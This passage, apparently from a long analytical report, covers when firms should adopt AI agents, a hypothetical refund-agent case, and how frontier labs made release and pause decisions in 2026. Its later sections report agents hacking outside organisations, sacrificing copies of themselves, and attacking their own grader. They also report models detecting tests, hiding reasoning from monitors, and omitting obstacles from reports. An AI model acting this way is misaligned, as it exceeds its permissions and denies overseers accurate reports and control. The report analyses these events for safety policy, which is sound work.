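- Wait: *δ* E[max(*Ak₀M* − *I*, 0)]
- Pilot: −*p* + *δ* E[max(*A*(*k₀* + *ℓ*)*M* − *I*, 0)]
- Deploy: *Ak₀m₀* − *I* + *δA*(*k₀* + *d*)[*m₀* + *ρ*(E[*M*] − *m₀*)]

Let *A*, *k₀*, *m₀* and *δ* all equal 1. Deployment costs 2, and the firm learns nothing from it. The later frontier is equally likely to be 1 or 3. A pilot costs 0.3 and raises the firm's ability from 1 to 1.5.

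| Choice | First period | Second period if the frontier is 1 | Second period if it is 3 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pilot | −0.3 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.95 |
| Deploy, *ρ* = 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Deploy, *ρ* = 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Deploy, *ρ* = 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If the frontier remains at 1, the firm that waits does not deploy, since it would pay 2 to earn 1. If the frontier reaches 3, that firm pays 2 to earn 3, while a firm that ran a pilot earns 4.5 because it has learned to use the technology better. Deploying now is worth exactly *ρ*, the share of later progress that the installed system can absorb. It therefore matches waiting when *ρ* is 50%, and matches the pilot only when *ρ* is 95%. A firm has more reason to deploy early if the design is replaceable, and to run a pilot first if it is rigid.

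A pilot is worthwhile only if the firm learns something from it that will still be useful after the model changes. If the firm learned nothing from this one, the pilot would be worth 0.2, less than doing nothing. Tewari's examples of lasting knowledge include which exceptions need human judgement and how to measure output quality. A firm may learn neither from a polished demonstration built on one model's interface.

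Faster progress can make immediate deployment less attractive. Suppose the later frontier will be 2 or 4 instead of 1 or 3. Waiting is then worth 1, the pilot 2.2 and deployment 2*ρ*, so even a perfectly replaceable system can't match the pilot. Uncertainty has a similar effect because it raises the value of waiting and piloting, which let the firm decline to deploy when progress disappoints. If everybody knew that the frontier would be 2, waiting would be worth nothing and the pilot 0.7, while deployment would still be worth *ρ*.

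The example assumes that the firm learns nothing from deployment, which is unlikely. If the firm learned as much from running the full system as from the pilot, deployment in the original example would be worth 0.5 + 1.5*ρ* and would match the pilot at *ρ* = 0.3 instead of 0.95. A firm that expects to learn mostly from real customers therefore has a much better reason to start early. Tewari also treats a replaceable design as free, but engineers have to build and maintain it.

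The model leaves out failures and harm to other people. Suppose a newly deployed system has a 10% chance of a fault that does 3 units of damage in the first period, and that engineers repair the fault before the second. The expected damage is 0.3, so a perfectly replaceable deployment is worth 0.7 and the firm should run the pilot. But if the damage falls on the firm's customers, the firm still values deployment at 1 and deploys the system.

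### Learning about harm by waiting or through use

That example also assumes that somebody finds the fault by the second period. Economists disagree about when to adopt risky technologies largely because they make different assumptions about how people discover the harm.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about this risk as time passes, however little they use the technology. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the best policy in the model is to adopt gradually, starting with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and speeding up later.

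In their illustration, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if it does, it arrives after 20 years on average. Damage in an affected sector is one to five times its output, and half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. Adoption should be this slow because a period without disaster is weak evidence of safety. After 20 such years, the chance that a disaster is still coming has fallen only from 20% to about 8%.

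Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement in a technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly, but only when the possible damage exceeds the technology's output. They assume that damage grows with the technology's ability, so a faster-improving technology does more harm if it goes wrong. Its benefits also lie further in the future, so a short delay forgoes relatively little of them. If the possible damage is smaller than the output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

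Firms in this model adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The sectors that could do the most harm to others may also adopt first, if they have the least to lose themselves. A separate tax for each sector would correct both problems, but a government would need to know a great deal to set it. A simpler rule lets low-risk sectors adopt when they choose and makes high-risk ones wait.

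The figures of 40 and 60 years depend heavily on the chosen inputs. The 20% is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and it doesn't measure the risk from uses such as automated bookkeeping. Acemoglu and Lensman say their results should be interpreted cautiously. They also acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, and that faster adoption could become best if regulation prevented misuse.

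In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) assumes that people discover harm through use. In the manuscript version, Gans sets the chance of discovering an existing harm equal to the share of possible users who adopt in the first period. An existing harm therefore has a 50% chance of being discovered if half of the possible users adopt, and no chance if none do.

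A hypothetical technology brings a benefit of 1 per period at full use, but there is a 35% chance that it also does damage of 3 per period, for a net loss of 2. The average result in the first period is 1 − 0.35 × 3, or −0.05, so a cautious government might forbid it. The table gives the total over two periods for different levels of use in the first period, with no discounting.

| Use in the first period | If users can withdraw | If they can't withdraw |
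|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Full | 0.60 | −0.10 |

When users can withdraw, full adoption is best. It loses 0.05 on average in the first period but reveals whether the technology is harmful. The technology has a 65% chance of being harmless, in which case everyone keeps it and gains another 1. When users can't withdraw, full adoption reveals the harm too late to avoid it. Half adoption is then best because it may reveal the harm before the other half commits.

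If a laboratory could settle the question in the same time, waiting would be worth 0.65 and nobody would have to bear the first-period risk. Gans thinks laboratory tests work best when the behaviour being tested stays the same in real use, and less well when people adapt to the technology, as pupils may when a chatbot can write their essays.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a regulator that decides case by case whether to allow a system's immediate release or require a limited trial first. After a trial, the regulator either allows its full release or withdraws it. They find that taxes on harm alone aren't enough, because developers and regulators hold different beliefs about the risk and a regulator can't observe what a developer expects.

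### A speed limit that responds to evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a firm decides how far to scale up a technology at each date, and it learns both from the larger scale and from the passage of time. It knows at least as much as the regulator. The firm gains more than society does if the technology succeeds, or loses less if it fails, so it is too willing to take risks.

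The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology if it were in charge, using only what it knows, and makes that path a legal maximum. The maximum changes with the evidence. For example, a regulator might let AI agents handle 5% of an industry's payments in the first year, then allow 20% in the second if the first goes well, or no increase if serious faults appear.

The policy works because firms remain free to go more slowly. If a firm that likes risk holds back, it has probably learned something bad, and society would want it to hold back too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case result, whatever the firm knows and however much it likes risk. When the technology can take only a finite number of sizes, this is also the only such policy that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

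The guarantee concerns the worst case, so another policy may do better in ordinary cases. A poorly informed regulator will also set a poor limit. In the model, the technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the benefit or harm grows with scale. This excludes a system that is safe in one office but dangerous in a million. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

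### How much adoption a firm can reverse

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that nobody can scale a technology back down, so their legal maximum never falls. Tightening it can only mean letting it rise more slowly or not at all. The assumption is right for open weights, which a developer can't recall, but wrong for a hosted agent that a firm can switch off.

Most cases lie between these two. A firm can switch off an agent but be unable to return to its old arrangement, because it has dismissed the staff who did the work or cancelled the old software. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to withdraw even if teachers found that they harmed learning. Each year of use makes withdrawal harder, because new employees arrive who have never worked any other way.

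A firm can therefore influence how reversible its own decision is. In a commentary, Gans (2024) argues that society should look for ways to make AI adoption more reversible, as insurance against unwelcome side effects. For a company, this might mean keeping the old software running and having a few people use it every week. In the two-period example, being able to withdraw raises the value of half adoption from 0.10 to 0.28 and makes full adoption worth trying.

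An agent that is easy to remove can still do irreversible harm, for example by sending a customer's private information to someone else, so a firm needs to ask both how easily it could remove the agent and what harm it couldn't undo.

### How far firms have gone with agents

Large companies are expanding their use of agents, according to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). Among respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among respondents from smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

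Use within any one department is much less common. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the survey drew 1,719 responses in May and June 2026. In IT, 12% of respondents reported scaling agents, the highest figure for any function, compared with 3% in manufacturing. Respondents described their own use, and "scaling" may mean anything from a dozen agents to thousands.

Firms that do use agents have tended to deal with their unreliability by restricting them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of them with systems in use, and interviewed 20 teams. It found that teams achieve reliability more through the design of the whole system than through better algorithms. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) summarises two other findings from the study: 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and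 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate them. The models have improved since then, so firms may now allow longer runs.

### A refund agent for one retailer

A hypothetical online retailer receives 1,000 refund requests a day, of which 900 are small, averaging $40, and 100 are large, averaging $300. An old program settles 700 of the small requests by applying fixed rules. Staff handle the other 200, which are too awkward for the rules, and all the large ones, at a cost of $4 per request. Together, the program and the staff pay money they shouldn't in 0.5% of cases.

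A new AI agent could handle every refund request for 20 cents each, but it would wrongly pay 1% of them. The retailer also fears that once a year, somebody might get the agent to pay 500 undeserved refunds of $300 in one night before anyone notices, a loss of $150,000.

The retailer is considering three arrangements:

- **Full replacement.** The agent handles everything.
- **Human approval.** The agent proposes every refund, and a person spends two minutes checking it, at a cost of $1. The checks stop three-quarters of wrong payments, including those on the bad night.
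- **Fixed limits.** The agent settles refunds under $100 by itself, and ordinary software stops it from paying more than $10,000 overnight. Large requests still go to staff, and the old program is ready to take over if the agent fails.

| Arrangement | Daily running cost | Wrong payments on an ordinary day | One bad night a year, per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | $1,200 | $330 | – | $1,530 |
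| Full replacement | $200 | $660 | $411 | $1,271 |
| Human approval | $1,200 | $165 | $103 | $1,468 |
| Fixed limits | $580 | $510 | $27 | $1,117 |

On ordinary days, full replacement costs $230 less than fixed limits. It is still cheaper overall if bad nights happen less than about once every 20 months. No trial of reasonable length could establish that, because by the rule of three, the retailer would need about five years without a bad night to be 95% confident. With fixed limits, the retailer doesn't need to know how often attackers will succeed, because it has decided in advance how much money they can take.

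The table omits the cost of maintaining the old program, the kind of cost that *against innovation tokens* warns about. If the program costs more than $154 a day to keep as a fallback, full replacement is cheaper than fixed limits even with one bad night a year. The retailer also needs enough staff for the fallback. If it keeps only enough for the 100 large requests, 200 awkward small ones will pile up each day the agent is down.

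A narrower use of the agent does better than any of the three. The old program already settles 700 simple requests for almost nothing and makes fewer wrong payments than the agent would. If the retailer keeps the old program for those requests and gives the agent only the 200 awkward small ones, the total falls to about $837 a day with the same overnight limit. This follows McKinley's advice to add an unfamiliar tool only where the familiar one can't do the job. It also avoids *negative flips* among the simple requests the old program gets right.

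### What a human check can catch

The high cost of human approval in the table depends on how quickly and accurately people can check a refund. If a one-minute check caught as many errors as the two-minute check, approval would cost $968 a day, making it the cheapest of the original three options. If it caught only half as many, approval would cost $1,236 a day. The retailer can measure accuracy by slipping some refunds it knows are wrong into the queue and counting how many the staff stop.

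People who review a system's proposals may stop fewer bad ones over time when 99 of every 100 deserve approval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "irony of automation" in industrial plants, but cautions that applying it to software agents is an analogy, not a measured result. The paper recommends placing human checks where a person can still change the outcome, such as before a refund is paid. It also recommends that each request for a decision include the options, a recommendation and the reason the system can't decide alone, so that people don't learn to ignore the messages.

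Staff needn't check every refund if the agent can flag the doubtful ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At this retailer, the same difference would mean 96 extra checks a day, so the retailer should compare agents on how much checking they need as well as on accuracy.

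### Rules outside the model

The retailer also has to decide which rules to leave to the agent's judgement. *trajectory-judge* (2026) uses a refund agent that must follow eight rules, including verifying the customer, looking up the order, confirming the customer's eligibility before moving money, and refunding exactly the authorised amount. Ordinary software can enforce most of these. For example, the payment program can reject any refund that has no matching eligibility check, whatever the agent has written.

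Putting a rule in a model's instructions isn't enough to ensure the model follows it. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), even a leading model broke a refund rule it had been given, but a check outside the model enforced the rule and passed the case to a person.

Such checks also make the model easier to replace, because the retailer can keep the payment limits, the eligibility check and a set of past refunds for testing when it changes models. In Tewari's terms, they raise *ρ*, the share of later progress that the system can absorb. They also preserve much of what the retailer learned from its pilot.

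Payment limits don't prevent every kind of harm. In one test in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer demands a refund far larger than the agent may give. The agent fails if it promises the refund or falsely claims to have referred the request to the finance department. Either response misleads the customer without triggering a payment limit, because no money moves. In an example from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent tells a customer about internal notes on that customer's past refunds. The retailer can prevent this particular leak by not giving the agent the notes.

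The table also leaves out customers whom the agent wrongly refuses. Suppose it turns away ten people a day who each deserve the average refund of $66. Together they lose $660, which appears as a saving in the retailer's accounts. This loss is an example of the difference between private and social damage in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. If customers could easily appeal to a person, some would get their money back, and the retailer could count errors that it otherwise has little reason to look for.

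### Starting small and keeping a way back

The retailer can learn most about its own agent by using it, as in Gans's model, because it doesn't know in advance how its customers will word their complaints. Meanwhile, it can limit the harm by having staff review every refund the agent proposes for the 200 awkward requests before issuing it. It should also decide beforehand what would end the trial, such as more than 20 wrong proposals in the first 1,000. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would fail this test less than once in 500 trials, and one with a rate of 3% would pass only about once in 30.

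Those 1,000 proposals take five days. The trial is cheap, but five days in June are poor evidence of how the agent will do in January, when people return their Christmas presents. After the trial, the retailer could let the agent pay refunds of up to $50 without approval, then $100, while staff continue to check a random sample. This resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, but has the advantage that the retailer can also lower the amount whenever the sample shows more mistakes.

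The retailer would have good reason to move the 700 simple requests to the agent too if the old program needed an expensive rewrite, or if a later agent made fewer mistakes on them than the fixed rules do. It could then move them in stages, as in a canary release. The retailer would be wise to keep the old program working through at least one January before dismissing the last person who knows how to run it.

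## How competition and safety rules shape the labs' release decisions

The retailer with the refund agent could run its trial for as long as it liked because it wouldn't lose customers to other shops. A developer of frontier models rarely has that much time. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that every week one company holds back, its rivals can release something better and win over customers, investors and researchers. Even if all the companies agree that a slowdown would make AI safer, none wants to slow down first.

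### Two developers and a month of safety work

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model that would benefit from another month of safety work. Each can delay release for that month or release the model immediately. The table gives their payoffs in arbitrary units, with A's listed first.

| | B holds back | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| A ships | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

If developer B waits, developer A earns 6 by shipping and 5 by waiting. If B ships, A earns 3 by shipping and 2 by waiting. A therefore ships whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each earns 3, although each would have earned 5 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, and it can happen even when neither developer is reckless or wrong about the risks.

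These payoffs already include a deduction of 2 for each developer that ships, to cover the losses it should expect from incidents, such as lawsuits and lost customers. If the deduction is *c* instead, shipping earns 8 − *c* when the rival holds back and 5 − *c* when the rival ships. Holding back still earns 5 and 2, so it is better in both cases when *c* is above 3. With a deduction of 4, for example, each developer holds back even without an agreement.

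A developer usually bears only part of the harm it causes. Suppose each early release causes 6 units of harm, of which the developer bears 2 and outsiders bear 4. If courts made the developer pay for half of the outsiders' losses, its share would rise to 4. But this would help only victims who can show whose model harmed them, and someone deceived by a fraudulent email usually can't.

Real developers face the same choice again with every model, so they have something to lose by shipping early. Suppose each holds back for as long as the other does, and always ships once the other has shipped. A developer that breaks the pattern gains 1 in the first round (6 instead of 5) and loses 2 in every later round (3 instead of 5). If it values each round at a fraction *δ* of the one before, breaking the pattern doesn't pay as long as

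2*δ* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 1,

which means that *δ* must be at least 1/3.

That condition is not demanding, but it assumes that each developer can see what the other does. At *δ* = 0.8, a developer would gain by cutting corners if it could do so unnoticed for five rounds, but not for four. A release is public, but a rival can't easily see how thoroughly the developer tested the model or when its staff began to use it. Developers also have to care about later rounds, and one that expects the next model to decide the whole contest has a *δ* near zero and will ship.

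### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models an AI race in which only the first team to finish counts. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's safety level.

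Suppose each team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 0.5 and a disaster at 0, and both know that A's capability is 0.1 higher than B's. If A chooses safety *s*, the chance of avoiding disaster, B can overtake it by choosing just under *s* − 0.1. Overtaking is worth about *s* − 0.1 to B, and losing is worth 0.5*s*, so B prefers to overtake whenever *s* is above 0.2. A can stay ahead only by cutting its safety to 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

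Suppose that neither team knows either capability, even its own, and that each capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Both teams then choose full safety, because a small cut in safety would improve their chance of winning too little to be worth the risk. If both capabilities were public, the chance of disaster would be about 42%, averaged over all the leads A or B might have. Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised that this information increased the danger. They also found that more teams, and more hostility between them, can increase it.

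Their model fits today's market only loosely, since releases come every few weeks and none has decided the competition. It still suggests that a developer can be pushed to hurry by knowing how capable a rival is. Two developers can both slow down if they know how carefully the other behaves, as in the repeated version of the two-developer example.

### Promises tied to capability

Developers have tried to settle release decisions in advance by publishing conditions that a model must meet. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying a model with *High* capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. A model with *Critical* capability, which could open new routes to such harm, also needs safeguards during development.

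The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Despite these conditions, *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* calls the clause an escape hatch.

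The clause has some logic. In the repeated example, both developers wait because each is ready to ship if the other does. The clause works less well when there is a third developer that has promised nothing, because one careless release by that company would allow the other two to relax even though neither had broken its word. OpenAI's conditions limit how far it could relax, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

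OpenAI also decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to the same critique, one test for Critical self-improvement depends on how quickly AI produces a "generational improvement", sustained for "several months", and the framework defines neither phrase. OpenAI said after the Hugging Face breach that it would update the framework, but its November system card for GPT-6.2 still used the High and Critical levels. According to the card, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity and was the first model OpenAI released externally to reach High in self-improvement.

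Anthropic's promises have changed more. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the company committed not to release any model it found too risky until it had sufficient protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an early retreat. Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of protection, including warning signs to test for, before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without having published those warning signs. A spokesperson said the 2023 policy was outdated and an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

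Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed Anthropic's larger promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In the two-developer example, this means Anthropic refuses to accept the payoff of 2. This conditional promise may be the only one a company in a close race can keep, but it makes a pause least likely when the race is closest.

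### OpenAI stops training twice

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, drawing on an investigation by the testing organisation METR, reports that the agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves to help the group, and tried to break into the program grading them. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and discovered that its models had also hacked three organisations. It adds that Meta's model had hacked one organisation and that Google's had hacked three in May. Google disclosed its cases in September after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*.

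OpenAI responded in August by pausing *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and training rewards the better attempts. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company paused because of the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold longer, until 28 August, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting that run.

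The company did not say how much the pause cost, but it said that meeting the new security standards took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and research delays. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used for the work it covers. If OpenAI spends $100 million running models on monitored work, monitoring costs about another $20 million. This cost is ongoing, and it is lower for a rival that monitors less.

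Two weeks were not enough to establish how safe Astra was. Rodriguez says that the model detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. She also says the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI has nonetheless cited the August pause as evidence that it keeps its commitment to slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard.

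The new monitoring was soon tested when an agent reached the internet during a training run on 20 September. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern and expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If that rule applied that day, the alert came in time but staff stopped the run about two hours late.

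Accounts differ on why OpenAI then paused training for a second time. Its own report cites that incident, whereas the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. The Straits Times reports that training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted 11 days at most. OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed until 23 October.

The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity tied to its agents.

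### A withheld model and its replacement

On 28 September, while the second pause was still in force, OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. This left the company without a new flagship at an awkward time. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock market listing to the following year, while Anthropic was about to list. Seven weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra put OpenAI back in a strong position, at least in its own tests. OpenAI says the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI does not seem to have lost its place among the leaders because of the delay, which is some evidence that holding a model back for a few weeks does less damage than developers fear.

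The delay's effect on safety is less clear. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model reported on its work, yet the GPT-6.2 models left obstacles out of their reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at getting past a monitor that reads its written reasoning. OpenAI compared these models with GPT-6 Astra, so they may still be a clear improvement on GPT-6.1.

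### Anthropic's three measures

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay on slowing AI development, in which he described three restrictions at his company. *Pretraining* is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

| What Anthropic restricted | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next frontier model | From November to January, at least six weeks | Better protection of the model's parameters against theft, and better alignment |
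| General release of new frontier models | No fixed date | The classifiers that detect misuse were not good enough for more capable models |
| Use of a new model that advances the frontier in research on later models | 14 days after training | Time to study a model before it helps to build its successors |

Some reports, including Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), apply the six weeks to the public release, but Amodei linked the release to the classifiers and gave no date for it. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei also says that the company limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

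Amodei said that no incident had prompted the pretraining delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

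Amodei considers six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, WPXI reports. But in September he had written that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it bought "even an extra year or two", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Six weeks is only 6% to 12% of that time.

The cost of the 14-day wait depends on how much the new model would speed up research, since staff can go on using the old one. If research would go *r* times as fast with the new model, a wait of *w* days sets it back by

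*w*(1 − 1/*r*) days.

A 14-day wait sets research back by little more than one day if the model would make research 10% faster, and by seven days if it would double the speed. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and a 90-day wait for a model that doubles the speed would set research back by 45 days. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits because the wait slows research most when AI is contributing most to it. METR, which examined Anthropic's data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI.

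### Doubts about motives

Anthropic made these announcements 11 days after its shares began trading. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original pretraining date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough and which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. Meanwhile, its products came out on time, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 appearing ten days before the listing.

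The same post supplies some evidence in Anthropic's favour. The company had already told prospective investors on 26 October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and it listed the delay among the risks to its business. The blogger believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement to investors could bring legal trouble. The disclosure also shows that the company decided on the delay before the listing.

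WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. An index provider was adding the company to its indexes that same day, which obliged some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. A good motive wouldn't make the delay effective, and outsiders can judge the delay only if someone independent can check the dates and the work.

### The costs of going alone

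Google did not join in. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had supported Amodei's September proposal. His support and Google's releases may be consistent, because in the two-developer example a company that would prefer everyone to wait still releases its models while competitors are free to release theirs. The number of releases doesn't show how carefully Google tested each model, and OpenAI and Anthropic also released models in those weeks.

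Many objections to slowing down concern China. If Chinese developers are six months behind and keep working, a six-week delay by every American developer would use up almost a quarter of the lead, or about an eighth if they are 12 months behind. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei believes, and would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

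Neither government has shown much interest in agreeing to one. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A president who believes the winner takes everything is in the same position as the developer with a *δ* near zero.

The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models two competitors in this position. The result depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, how sure they are that this advantage exists, and how much harm losing control would do. Both may pause, both may race, or the leader may pause while the laggard tries to catch up. They may also both prefer to pause but fear that the other won't. The newspaper argues that Amodei expects the laggard to keep going and that his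 plan relies on limits on chip exports to hold it back. In the preprint's model, though, the laggard stops when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, and cutting its chip supply does not change how harmful it thinks a catastrophe would be.

Waiting also postpones benefits. OpenAI says that one of its recent models began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and a limit set just below that model's level would have delayed those results. Rodriguez replies that people could keep using today's systems, whose potential is far from exhausted. This addresses the concern that a slowdown would take away existing tools, but it does less for customers waiting for better ones, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which does the same professional work for under a third of the cost.

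Others fear that large companies would write the rules to suit themselves. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who says that developers with large legal teams could use safety rules to shut out newcomers. He adds that Amodei writes for pages about making AI trustworthy but devotes none to the officials who would have power over it. The economist George Stigler argued decades ago that industries tend to acquire the regulation that governs them. A rule that applied only above a very high level of capability would spare small companies at first, but more of them would reach that level as training gets cheaper.

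### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's main answer to the problem of trust is to let outside evaluators work inside the laboratories. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that, under the terms he proposed in September, the evaluators would have desks, entry badges, company computers and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could publish their conclusions without the company's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees.

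OpenAI soon made the same commitment. Johnson reports that by the end of November Anthropic had brought in METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. thezvi doubts that either company has given evaluators everything an employee would see, because both have trade secrets to protect.

Embedded evaluators address the weak point of the repeated example, which is that a developer may cut corners unnoticed. They could report that a company had started pretraining early, or that its staff had used a new model for research on day three of a 14-day wait. METR and Redwood's findings at OpenAI suggest that evaluators can also discover problems the company has missed. But they have no power to stop anything, and a lab that hasn't invited any evaluators remains as hard to observe as before.

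### Proposals for common limits

In his September essay Amodei also proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments then seek wider agreements, including with China. In his November essay he discussed legislation that, as Mathur summarises it, would require companies to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models and could block their training, use or release. The law would also require embedded evaluators, limit the use of AI to build its successors, and control the overall pace of progress.

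thezvi supports audited risk reports but can't see how to specify one that a reluctant company would find difficult to game. For pacing, Johnson reports two options. Congress could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or it could block models above certain levels of capability until safeguards have improved. Amodei prefers the second because it encourages companies to build safer technology. Under such a rule, the developer that finished its safety work first could ship first, so competition would push towards safety work instead of away from it. That depends on someone outside the companies deciding when the safeguards are good enough.

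Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed that developers agree on a limit based on a measurement and not pass it until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour better.

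*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it was not trained on. OpenAI reports log-perplexity on its own program code. This is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower values are better. The right-hand column converts each figure into a typical value of *p* (strictly, the geometric mean), assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

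| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
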